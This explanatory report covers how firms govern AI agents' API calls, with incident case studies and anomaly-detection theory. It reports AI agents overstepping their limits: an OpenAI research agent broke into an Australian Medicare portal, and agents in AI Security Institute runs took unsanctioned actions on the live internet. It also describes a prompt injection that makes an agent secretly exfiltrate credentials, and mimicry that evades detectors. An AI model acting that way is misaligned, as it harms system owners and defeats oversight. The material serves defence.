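# API governance layers for AI agents: endpoint limits, anomaly detection under valid credentials, and rapid isolation

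## What an API governance layer does between an agent and the systems it calls

An API governance layer is a set of components between an AI agent and the systems it calls. It authorises and records the agent's requests, scores them for signs of abnormal use and blocks them when necessary. Firms have long put similar controls in front of ordinary software. But a language model chooses each of an agent's requests as it runs, so the people who deploy the agent cannot list in advance exactly which requests it will make.

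"AI agent" here means a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions by calling tools. The official US wording is close to that. In NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a joint document from the national standards institute, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, an agent typically consists of at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that equips it with tools. (Recent US government documents write "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier ones wrote "AI".)

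Many of those tools are wrappers around APIs. An API (application programming interface) lets one program ask another to act, and an endpoint is one operation the API offers, such as "read a customer record". The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard that agents use to find and call tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a research review, cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. A growing share of these tools make changes rather than only look up information.

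A caller normally presents an access token to use an endpoint. The token is a credential, usually short-lived, that shows what the caller may do, and the set of permissions attached to it is called its scope. MCP relies on OAuth for its tokens. OAuth is a widely used standard that lets one program act on a person's behalf without holding that person's password. The agent's calls must pass through a server called the gateway, which enforces the layer's decisions.

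A customer-support agent at an online shop, for example, is allowed to read a support ticket, read the customer record tied to that ticket, and issue a refund of up to $50. It can make no more than 5 calls a second. The shop's systems have many other endpoints, such as those for changing an address, exporting the customer list, or deleting a ticket, but the agent has no reason to use them.

### The path of one call

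A customer reports that a $30 headset arrived broken. The agent reads the ticket and the customer record, and its model proposes a refund. The proposal is only text that gives a tool name, an order number, and an amount. The program around the model, called the agent's runtime, turns that text into an API request and sends it to the gateway with the agent's access token. Surapani and colleagues base their whole analysis on this step because it is where a model's plan starts to affect another system.

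The gateway identifies the agent by checking that a trusted issuer signed the token, that the token has not expired, and that it belongs to the support agent. It then sends the details of the request (the agent, the endpoint, the ticket, the $30 amount and the number of calls in the last second) to a policy engine, a separate component that holds the rules. The engine returns "allow" or "deny". If the model had proposed $300, or asked for a customer record unconnected to the ticket, the engine would have denied the request and it would not have reached the shop's systems. Security engineers call the engine a policy decision point and the gateway a policy enforcement point. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post on agent identity, points to AuthZEN, a specification that standardises the exchange between such components, so that a firm does not have to rewrite its rules in every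 application.

The refund is within the rules, so the gateway forwards the request to the refund system. It logs the agent, the endpoint, the arguments, the decision and the result, then returns the reply to the agent. The agent's model uses the reply to propose the next step. The agent can repeat this loop many times for one ticket.

A detector then scores the call by comparing it and the calls before it with a baseline, a statistical description of the agent's normal calls. Valenzuela's *The Agent Identity Problem* suggests that a baseline include the volume, timing and destinations of requests, and the order of API calls. A high score can lead to an alert, revocation (withdrawing a credential or permission before it expires), or isolation (cutting the agent off from the systems it can affect while keeping its state for investigation).

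Designers can have the detector score each call before the gateway forwards it, but this delays every legitimate call. If the detector works from the log instead, a suspicious refund will already have gone out by the time anyone is alerted.

### Who is calling, whether they may, and whether it makes sense

The gateway handles authentication by checking who is calling. The policy engine handles authorisation by checking whether the rules allow that caller to take the requested action. The detector checks whether the caller's behaviour makes sense given the job and the agent's usual behaviour.

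Surapani and colleagues separate authentication from authorisation, which people often treat as the same thing, because the two fail differently. An agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority to take a particular action for a particular person, and a system that checks only the agent's identity will miss that.

Authentication also does not always establish who is making a request. Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. Bearer tokens and static API keys do not prove identity, as NIST points out, and they often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. Many people give an agent their own password, which makes the agent's actions indistinguishable from their own in a log. The post recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates it, and that tokens be short-lived and narrow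 in scope. It also recommends protocols such as DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which require a caller to prove that it holds the secret key matching the token, so a copied token is useless without the key.

Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) goes further. It argues that ordinary identity management assumes long-lived human accounts, whereas agents are short-lived, update themselves and act for many users at once. It proposes giving each agent a short-lived, unique identity bound to verifiable claims, such as the signature of its current code and model, and validating those claims at every critical operation. These checks should expose an agent whose code someone has altered, but not an unaltered agent misled by a malicious email.

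### How valid credentials come to do harm

Valid-credential misuse is harmful use of an API by a caller whose credentials pass every check. It can happen because someone stole the credentials, because an agent followed malicious instructions in text it read, or without any attacker involved.

Suppose a thief copies the support agent's bearer token. The gateway accepts the thief's calls as the support agent's, so the thief needs no password, triggers no second-factor prompt, and leaves no unusual login to notice. Valenzuela puts identity attacks and token theft at 31% of breaches of Microsoft 365, so this is a common way for accounts to be compromised. The thief opens a ticket, reads the customer record tied to it, and moves to the next, making two calls per record. At 5 calls a second, that is 18,000 calls and 9,000 customer records an hour. The policy engine allows every call because each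 record belongs to an open ticket. Only the pattern of calls is abnormal, since the agent appears to read 9,000 tickets in an hour and answer none of them.

Prompt injection lets an attacker direct an agent without first stealing its credentials, by hiding instructions in material the agent reads. In Valenzuela's example, an agent is asked to summarise a vendor's contract. The contract contains instructions, invisible to a human reader, to collect the credentials the agent can see, send them to an outside address and not mention it. The agent follows them, and the user receives a summary with no sign of the attack. Identity checks don't detect it because the agent is using its own valid token on the expected machine throughout.

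Surapani and colleagues treat this as a way around authorisation and a variant of the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate powers for somebody who has none. They suggest tracking both how authority passed from the user through the operator to the agent and where each piece of content came from. A ticket is data, and its author has no authority to order refunds. But a policy engine that checks only the chain of authority will treat a refund request prompted by the ticket as authorised, because the agent is allowed to make such requests.

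How much the layer helps against prompt injection depends on the injected instruction. If a poisoned ticket contains an instruction to post credentials to an outside address, authorisation blocks it because that operation isn't on the support agent's list. If the instruction is to refund $50, the endpoint, amount and rate are all permitted, and the anomaly detector may not flag one more refund of that size. Tight permissions limit a hijacked agent to what it could already do, which for this agent still includes issuing refunds and accessing personal data.

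An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. The joint NIST, NSA and CISA document uses the term "control incident" for cases where an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the actions. The definition covers both explicit and implicit policies, which makes sense for describing harm, but a gateway's policy engine can enforce only written rules.

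Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and that in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The agents did not have to escape the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, because they could already do more than anyone had meant to authorise. They were working on hacking problems, so the rate (about 8% of runs) doesn't show how often a support agent would take unsanctioned actions. A support agent's mistake would be more mundane, such as misreading the returns policy and sending $50 to everyone who mentions a late parcel.

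### Two rules from 1975, and why the check sits outside the agent

The layer's design rests on two rules that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Least privilege means that every program and user gets only the permissions the task needs. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access for authorization. The layer needs both rules, because narrow permissions protect little if the agent can reach the database by another route, and a gateway that handles every call adds only a log if its rules let everything through.

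For an agent, complete mediation means deciding whether to allow each call, rather than granting broad access once at startup. Least privilege is harder to apply when an agent's needs are unpredictable. The support agent needs only three endpoints, but a coding agent or research assistant may need tools that nobody foresaw, so its operator has to choose between permissions that are too broad and an agent that keeps getting stuck.

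NIST warns in its post that if a stuck agent asks a human for approval each time, people learn to click "allow" without reading the requests. Similarly, users who receive enough login prompts on their phones eventually approve an attacker's.

The check is safer outside the agent's runtime, where the model reads tickets, web pages and tool results that may carry injected instructions. A check inside the agent would be easier to build and could inspect the model's reasoning as well as its requests. But a limit in the prompt ("never refund more than $50") is just more text for the model to weigh against the rest. A limit in the runtime's code is harder to bypass, though the agent may be able to run commands and change files on the same machine. A gateway on a separate server, which alone holds the credentials that the refund system accepts, refuses a $300 refund whatever the model has read.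 For the same reason, Surapani and colleagues do not treat the planning model as an inherently trusted decision-maker, and NIST's post describes "model-only" guardrails as not yet fully equipped for the security problems agents bring.

The drawback is that the gateway has less context. It receives a request for $50 and a ticket number, and cannot easily determine whether a broken headset or a hidden instruction prompted the request. It also does not protect systems that the agent can reach without going through it. NIST's post describes the common practice of running agents on an employee's own computer under the employee's account, which gives the agent all of that person's access and makes its actions look like that person's. The post adds that even a strictly limited agent may gain more access by exploiting vulnerabilities or using orphaned credentials that nobody has cleaned up. Complete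 mediation therefore depends partly on the state of systems unrelated to the agent.

### What official guidance asks for

The main official text on the subject, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), is a draft paper containing a list of questions for the public. It was written on behalf of the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example security systems from commercial products. The draft appeared in February 2026 and was open for comment until 2 April.

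They ask what information should make up an agent's identity, and whether that identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task. On authentication, they ask what counts as strong proof for an agent and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. On authorisation, they ask how an operator can establish least privilege when it cannot fully predict what the agent will need to do, and whether policies can change when an agent gains new tools. They also ask how sensitive the result is when an agent combines data from several sources, and whether the user may see it. Surapani and colleagues make a similar point in their research, naming limits on aggregation and enforcement at run time as the main unresolved gaps. The remaining questions are about tamper-proof logs that lead back to a human's authorisation, and how to prevent prompt injection or limit its damage.

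The project's questions mostly concern who is calling and what they may do, and none is specifically about anomaly detection. The project covers only agents inside an enterprise and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later.

NIST received over 600 formal replies, which have shaped a planned NCCoE project to demonstrate how to identify, authenticate and authorise agents, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a November conference session by one of the paper's authors. The August blog post drew on the same replies. On 15 September NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, which the August post had listed as a draft. The guidelines tell federal agencies and cloud providers how to issue, verify and revoke tokens, including those for API access, as Jadhav (2026) describes in *NIST and CISA finalize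 token security guidance for federal cloud systems*. A second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October.

The ten voluntary practices in the October document from NIST, NSA and CISA include monitoring for unexpected activity, securing the monitors themselves, and mitigating and shutting down undesired activity. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but according to the document they may also suit organisations that deploy such agents.

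Firms do not yet have an official blueprint for their support agents. NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, has a summary of the comments and a resource hub, and accepts feedback on a rolling basis. NCCoE has yet to publish the draft project description. The practice guide, with an example system built in the centre's laboratories, would follow.

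## Case reports: incidents in which the credentials were valid

In August 2025 an intruder used tokens belonging to an AI chat agent to copy data out of hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts. The tokens were valid, so the API accepted them, and only the pattern of calls was unusual. Google's investigators and one of the victims, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, both published reports, and Cloudflare's describes the intrusion almost call by call.

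### Salesloft Drift

Salesloft makes software for sales teams. Its chat agent, Drift, talks to visitors on a company's website, and many companies connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer contacts, sales records and support cases. Each connection relied on an OAuth token that Salesloft stored in its Amazon Web Services (AWS) environment. *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025), a case study by the security firm SpecterOps, argues that most customers probably saw Drift as just an approved app, even though anyone who broke into Salesloft's AWS environment could also get into their Salesforce data.

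The intruder took months to reach the tokens. According to Salesloft's notice to customers, as reported by The Record, the intruder had access to a company GitHub account from March to June 2025, downloaded the contents of several code repositories and added a guest user. SpecterOps says Salesloft kept deployment secrets in GitHub, so access to GitHub also put its AWS environment at risk. The intruder got into Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens. All of this happened outside the customers' own systems, where the first sign of the intrusion was a login with Drift's credentials.

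Google's report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the misuse from 8 August to at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations. The intruder exported large volumes of data and then searched it for passwords, AWS keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Larsen and colleagues think the intruder's main purpose was to collect such credentials.

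The attackers stole refresh tokens as well as access tokens from Salesloft. A program uses a refresh token to get a new access token without asking the user again. Short-lived access tokens are a standard defence against theft, but they protect much less if the thief can keep renewing them, so Salesloft had to revoke both kinds.

### What the API saw

Cloudflare (2025) reconstructed the intruder's requests to its Salesforce account from logs. The main ones, in UTC, were:

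| Time | Request |
|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14 | Log in, then list every type of record in the account |
| 13 August, 19:33 | Look up the structure of support cases, then run a broad query on them |
| 14 August, 00:17 | Count the accounts, contacts and users |
| 14 August, 04:34 | Fetch up to 5,000 rows on which staff had worked on which cases |
| 14 August, 11:09 | Fetch details of the organisation and of 20 recently active users |
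| 16 August, 19:28 | Count the support cases |
| 17 August, 11:11:56 | Start a bulk export of the support cases, which ran until 11:15:18 |
| 17 August, 11:15:42 | Delete the export job |

Each call in this table could be legitimate on its own. A sales dashboard might count support cases every morning, and firms use bulk export for backups. Larsen and colleagues note that the intruder did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. Checking only that the token was valid and that its permissions covered the request would have let every call through.

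The calls were abnormal because a website chat agent appeared to be making them. An integration that has been running for months has little need to inventory the whole account or look up which staff handled a case, and even less need to export every support case in under three and a half minutes. The attacker deleted the export job 24 seconds after it finished, but the logs remained, so Cloudflare could later reconstruct the theft.

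The calls also came from unusual addresses, though this was less clear-cut. At Cloudflare the intruder used one address at AWS and, for the export, another at the hosting company DigitalOcean. Drift itself ran on AWS, so a rule would have needed Drift's exact addresses to catch the AWS one. Across the wider campaign, Larsen and colleagues list about 18 addresses belonging to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and these should be easier to flag. They also list the labels that the intruder's software sent with its requests, including "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0". A detector configured with Drift's normal label could have flagged that one on the first call.

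Neither Google nor Cloudflare published what Drift's normal traffic looked like, so outsiders can't tell how far the intruder's calls departed from it, or how many harmless sessions a detector would also have flagged. Cloudflare recommends monitoring for large exports and unfamiliar login locations. It also recommends limiting third-party apps to the access they need and accepting their calls only from known addresses, neither of which requires a baseline. If Cloudflare's chat agent could work without bulk export, denying it that operation would have stopped the fastest part of the theft, although the intruder could still have read cases through ordinary queries.

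The timing matters more than any single feature. Cloudflare's intruder spent about four and a half days on reconnaissance before starting the export. Detecting that reconnaissance would have given a security team days to act, rather than the three minutes it would have had if it detected only the export.

Attackers who automate the early steps may not leave defenders days to respond. Elastic Security Labs' *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* describes an AI-run intrusion in which the attacker's software made 56 API calls in 141 milliseconds. Under a limit of 5 calls a second, like the one on the shop's support agent, the same calls would have taken about 11 seconds, which is too fast for a person to step in but long enough for an automatic block. Despite the fast calls, the intrusion ran for 16 days across eight AWS identities.

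### Who noticed, and when the access ended

On 20 August, 12 days after the first misuse, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Neither Larsen and colleagues nor Cloudflare says who first noticed the misuse or when, so the public record does not show how many of those days passed before detection.

Cloudflare did not notice the intrusion and began responding on 23 August, when Salesforce and Salesloft told it about unusual Drift activity. By then the intruder had been gone for six days and Salesloft had cut the connection. Salesloft had posted a notice on its website on 20 August, but nobody had yet notified Cloudflare, which had no indication that the revocation might relate to its own systems. Once alerted, Cloudflare disabled the Drift user account, replaced credentials for its other integrations, and searched the stolen text for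 secrets. It found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them all. It has seen no suspicious use of them.

The revocation on 20 August also missed some tokens. Salesloft had indicated, on the data then available, that customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August Google confirmed that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift's email integration and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and switched off the integration. The email tokens had stayed valid about a week longer than the Salesforce ones because responders did not yet know they had been stolen.

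### The Medicare portal, where the agent had no credentials

In June 2026, an OpenAI research agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Portal, an Australian government website with data on health spending. The agent itself did the damage in this case, whereas Drift's chat agent had done nothing wrong. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent to study public spending on medicine, and that it tried different techniques to get the information it was looking for.

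The agent in OpenAI's Medicare breach did not use valid credentials. The timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts that an Australian minister tabled in parliament, and it quotes OpenAI's notice. The agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions "without a private account or password". It read parts of the program's internal files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or credentials, or set up lasting access.

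So the Medicare breach was an ordinary intrusion carried out by an agent, not misuse of valid credentials, but it does show a gap in what a governance layer can cover. The agent reached the portal as an anonymous visitor, so the portal had no token to revoke and no baseline for that caller. Only OpenAI could have tied the requests to an agent and stopped them, by routing the agent's outgoing traffic through its own gateway. Even then, the rules would have been hard to write, because a list of permitted sites would not have been enough. The gateway would also have had to distinguish reading a public site from probing it.

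The agent got in around 4 or 5 in the morning on 19 June, Australian eastern time, after failing to get non-public data from another government body. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September, the team emailed the public tip inbox of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The agency's security staff saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

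Coker quotes Ax Sharma, head of research at the security firm Manifold Security, who argues that if OpenAI can't see its own agent doing this in real time, other organisations should assume they can't either without dedicated monitoring. That seems fair, though more logging alone would not have shortened those 54 days. OpenAI found the incident in a review of past runs, so the evidence must have been in its records for weeks before anyone recognised it. A person or program had to be reading the logs as the agent worked. Telling the server's owner took another month.

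### When the gateway is the target

By the previous section's argument, credentials are safest in a separate gateway, because a hijacked agent can't leak a key it doesn't hold. But anyone who breaks into the gateway may get everyone's keys at once.

Attackers already look for such places. Many firms run an AI gateway, a server that passes requests from their applications to AI models and sometimes to other tools. Like an API gateway, it often also checks callers' identities, keeps logs and enforces rules. LiteLLM is a popular open-source program for running one.

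Amazon has seen AI agents searching for these servers. Moses, writing on Amazon's security blog in November 2026, reports that decoy servers recorded requests between 3 October and 5 November from agents that criminals were running on ARTEX, an open-source tool for automated penetration testing (breaking into systems with the owner's permission). Some requests contained the agents' working memory from earlier operations, which gave Amazon an unusual view of the attackers' side of the campaigns. The agents wanted the API keys that programs such as LiteLLM and Dify, a platform for building AI applications, use to reach model providers and other services, according to Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys*. Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) reports that the agents scan for any exposed gateway that holds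 keys, not only those two programs.

Wiz, a cloud security company, got a similar result from decoys it ran for 90 days. It recorded sustained attacks on LiteLLM, MCP servers and several other AI services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026). The attacks included prompt injection and attempts to extract credentials from running systems. Decoys are good evidence that attackers are trying, but they can't show how often attacks succeed against a real gateway, which might be better defended or unreachable from the internet.

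In at least one real incident, on 12 June 2026, the security firm Darktrace saw a customer's server called "LiteLLM-Proxy" mining cryptocurrency for an intruder (KBI.Media, *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface*, 2026). Stolen computing time is a fairly mild harm, but the server also had permission to use Amazon Bedrock, through which AWS customers run AI models. Jason Soroko of the certificate company Sectigo told SiliconANGLE (2026) that such a machine is "a control point for AI operations", since it handles identity, prompts, logs, policy and access to models.

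LiteLLM itself had been the victim of a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software before its users install it. According to the written version of a public meeting (LiteLLM, 2026), a malicious version appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026 on PyPI, the public site from which Python programmers download packages. A second followed soon after. PyPI quarantined both after about 40 minutes and, with the LiteLLM team's help, had deleted them by 16:00.

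On machines that installed either version, the malicious code collected server login keys, AWS and Azure credentials, database passwords, the history of typed commands, and cryptocurrency wallets (Willison, 2026). LiteLLM's developers believe the compromise came through Trivy, a security scanner they used to check their own software before release.

The malicious code in LiteLLM took secrets from any machine that installed the package, whether a programmer's laptop or a gateway, so the incident only partly fits its frequent description as a gateway breach that exposed everyone's keys. Customers who ran the project's official gateway image were unaffected, according to the notice reproduced in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* (2026), because that image fixes the exact version of each component and did not use the compromised packages. The developers paused releases while they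 reviewed their process. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) dates the next clean release to 30 March and credits it to a new build system with isolated environments.

Drift is the better example, although nobody called it a gateway. Salesloft kept tokens for hundreds of customers in one environment, and one break-in there exposed all of them. The same risk exists on a smaller scale inside a single firm. If 40 agents each hold three keys, an attacker who takes over one agent gets three keys. An attacker who takes over a gateway that holds the keys for all 40 gets 120, along with control of the rules and the logs that might have revealed the theft.

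Gathering the keys is probably still the better choice for most firms, because one server is easier to patch and watch than 40 agents that read untrusted text. But it trades frequent small losses for a rare large one. The firm can limit the large loss by keeping the gateway off the public internet and having the systems behind it refuse keys sent from any other address, so that a copied key is useless elsewhere. It can also store the keys in a separate credential broker that hands them out one task at a time.

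### From first misuse to cut-off

| Case | First misuse | Detection | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, whole campaign (Larsen and colleagues) | 8 August 2025 | Not stated | 20 August for Salesforce tokens, about 28 August for email tokens |
| Drift at Cloudflare (Cloudflare) | 12 August 2025 | 23 August, when the vendors told it | 20 August, by Salesloft |
| Medicare portal, no credentials used (Information Age) | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August at OpenAI, 11–15 September at Services Australia | Repairs under way by 14 September |
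| LiteLLM packages (LiteLLM) | 24 March 2026, 10:39 UTC | Within about 40 minutes | Quarantine after about 40 minutes, deletion by 16:00 UTC |

The 40-minute figure for LiteLLM makes the response look slightly faster than it was. Quarantine stopped new installations, but secrets that the malicious code had already copied stayed usable until each owner replaced them, and no public timeline covers those replacements.

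Averaging these figures or treating them as typical would be a mistake, because the table includes only incidents that somebody noticed and published dates for. Cloudflare chose to release a log precise to the second. The Australian emails became public because a senator asked for them. Nearly all of the other organisations that Google counted as potentially affected by Drift have no comparable timeline in this evidence. Thefts that nobody has noticed are also missing, and they would make the real delays longer.

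Successful defences are missing as well, since a blocked call usually leaves only an unpublished log entry. ai.rud.is (2026), a security blog, gives a rare account of some blocked calls. The blogger left decoy AWS credentials for thieves to find, and within seconds of taking them the thieves' software tried them on an AI model in Amazon Bedrock. The credentials identified a real role, but a policy attached to that role denied everything, so AWS refused each request. If a firm's real key had been under a similarly strict policy, there would have been no breach to report.

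Small mistakes rarely make the news either. If the shop's support agent misread the returns policy and wrongly refunded 50 customers $50 each, the shop would lose $2,500 and might assume that more customers than usual had been due refunds that month.

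## Theory: what anomaly detection can infer from valid API calls

A token check cannot distinguish the support agent from a thief who has copied its token, so a detector has to infer the difference from their calls. The idea goes back to Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), which hypothesizes that people who exploit a system use it abnormally and leave traces in its records. The paper considers misuse of valid accounts. Someone with a stolen password may log in at an odd hour and browse directories the owner never opens. An employee who leaks documents may send them to a printer they don't normally use.

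The alternative is to write down in advance what an attack looks like and search for that pattern, called a signature. Signatures work well for known attacks. Axelsson (2000) writes in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that anomaly detection promises to catch abuses of legitimate privileges that are hard to describe in a policy. Experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that have escaped human control, favoured it for previously unseen threats. But its record in cybersecurity is mixed, and hand-written signatures have historically done better.

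### What a baseline contains

Denning's detector compares each new record with a profile, a baseline of how one user or program uses a resource. The profiles cover the number of events, the time between them and how much of the resource each event consumes. For an agent behind a gateway, the records come from the log of its calls. The table lists six kinds of feature that a firm can extract from such a log, with invented figures for the online shop's support agent.

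| Feature | Normal for the support agent | What would stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint frequencies | About 3 refunds for every 10 customer records | Hundreds of customer records and no refunds |
| Call order | Ticket, then customer record, then perhaps a refund | A refund before any ticket |
| Volume | About 40 tickets an hour | 9,000 tickets an hour |
| Arguments | Refunds of varying amounts up to $50 | A run of refunds of exactly $50 |
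| Data flow | The customer number comes from the ticket the agent has just read | A customer number that appears in no ticket |
| Timing | Gaps of several seconds while the model works | Gaps of a few milliseconds |

A detector can combine several features into one score. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) builds a profile from the last 20 calls: how often each tool occurs, how varied its arguments are, and how the calls are spaced. The score is the Mahalanobis distance between this profile and the normal one. This distance measures each deviation against that feature's usual spread and allows for features that normally rise and fall together. For example, if customer reads and ticket reads normally rise together, ten extra of each add little to the score.

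Anomaly detection can work without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan et al., 2025) uses only the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls, all of which a gateway can log. It first checks whether the order matches patterns from past runs, then whether the calls make sense together. If a clinic's triage agent calls its tools in a familiar order but sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the run passes the first check but fails the second.

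The firm also has to choose whose behaviour the baseline describes. An agent's own past gives the closest comparison but takes time to collect. Comparing the agent with its peers works from the first day if the peers do the same job. *ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) attributes many false alarms in operating-system monitoring to groups that are too broad. Some detectors put a program that only displays files in the same class as a web server, although they behave very differently. A third choice is a baseline for each type of task, since a refund request and a question about delivery lead to different calls even from the same agent.

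Finer baselines avoid some false alarms. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a large company modelled on Google's published infrastructure and kept a separate volume baseline for each account, database table and hour of the day. A baseline that ignored the hour raised alarms about nightly backups. But each finer baseline is built from less data. A shop with 40 agents, 24 hours and 10 types of ticket would need 9,600 baselines, many of them built from only a handful of calls.

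### Scoring a sequence of calls

Suppose the log shows that after reading a customer record, the support agent opens the next ticket 69% of the time, issues a refund 30% of the time, and reads another customer record 1% of the time. A simple detector treats these shares as probabilities and multiplies them to get the probability of a sequence of calls. This model is a Markov chain, in which the probability of each call depends only on the call before it.

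Five customer reads in a row contain four steps from one customer record to another, so their joint probability is 0.01^4, or 10^-8. That is below any sensible threshold for so short a sequence, so the detector raises an alarm.

Every long sequence has a low joint probability, even when the agent is working normally. If the agent goes from a ticket to its customer record 98% of the time, and from there to the next ticket 69% of the time, it takes both steps with a probability of about 0.68. Fifty such tickets in a row have a joint probability of about 3 × 10^-9, which is lower than that of the five suspicious reads. A detector therefore has to compare sequences of equal length or average the score per step. The average step in the fifty tickets has a probability of 0.82, against 0.01 for the suspicious reads.

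The multiplication is also valid only if each repeat is as unlikely as the one before. That isn't true of a ticket about a family with five accounts, where one repeat makes another quite likely. If every repeat after the first has a probability of one half, about one customer read in 800 starts a run of five, rather than one in a hundred million. A shop with thousands of tickets a day would get several of these false alarms daily.

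A detector that checks only call order would miss the thief who made 18,000 calls an hour with the support agent's token, because each transition between calls is among the agent's most common. A detector that counts calls would catch the theft immediately. One that tracks endpoint frequencies would also catch it, because if 30% of customer reads normally lead to a refund, the chance of twenty reads in a row without one is 0.7^20, or about 0.08%.

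### When the harmful calls look normal

An anomaly detector gives a theft the same score as normal work if the theft matches the order, pace and mix of the agent's normal calls. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, named this limit mimicry and confirmed it experimentally on a real detector.

The information in the log limits what any detector can achieve, however good its statistical model. A detector in effect picks out a set of possible sessions that will trigger an alarm. Its recall is the share of attacks that fall in this set, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that do. Recall minus the false positive rate can't exceed the total variation distance between attacks and normal work, which is the largest such difference that any set of sessions could produce. If the distance is 0.3, a detector with a false positive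 rate of 1% catches at most 31% of attacks. If the distance is zero, the detector does no better than chance. Raising the limit requires recording something new that differs between attacks and normal work, such as the address a call came from or what the user originally asked for.

Imitating normal work slows a thief down. At 40 tickets an hour, 9,000 customer records take 225 hours, more than nine days, instead of one hour. But the delay doesn't help when a single call does the harm, as with the injected $50 refund, which comes at the usual point in the sequence.

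API calls can also be harmful in combination. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, point out that a series of individually authorised steps may lead to an outcome that was not considered when any single step was authorised. A detector with a long memory could catch some of these cases, but it also accumulates noise. In Canale's simulation, each suspicious signal raised an account's risk score, which then faded. Lengthening the score's half-life from 1 hour to 24 hours increased false alarms from 9.7 to 120 a day. The share of attacks that analysts could find within a limit of ten false alarms a day fell from 56% to 33%.

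Even with the 24-hour half-life, a signal from the Cloudflare intruder's first login would have faded to about 4% of its original strength by the time of the export, about four and a half days later. Canale concludes that slow attacks need a separate detector with a longer horizon.

### One attack among 10,000 sessions

Even when attacks do look different, most of a good detector's alerts can be false because attacks are rare. Overlooking this is the base-rate fallacy, which Axelsson explains with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people with a wrong result far outnumber the sick.

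Now take a firm whose agents run 10,000 sessions a day, one of them malicious. The detector has a recall of 67% and a false positive rate of 1%. The volume and the recall are realistic: Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ADR*, report more than 10,000 agent sessions a day at Uber, and their detector caught 67% of the attacks in a benchmark. The other two figures are assumptions. The precision, or share of alerts that are right, is then:

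precision = (attacks × recall) ÷ (attacks × recall + harmless sessions × false positive rate)

= (1 × 0.67) ÷ (1 × 0.67 + 9,999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.7%

The security team gets about 100 false alarms a day and two real ones every three days. Even if the detector caught every attack, only about 1% of alerts would be real. For half the alerts to be real, false alarms would have to fall to 0.67 a day, the same rate as real ones. That requires a false positive rate of about 0.007%, or one harmless session in 15,000.

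A detector may still not be good enough if half its alarms are false. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, but research on people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings are false. Axelsson's example was a small office with a million log records and two intrusions a day. A detector there needed a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 events, a target that the anomaly detectors of the time missed by orders of magnitude.

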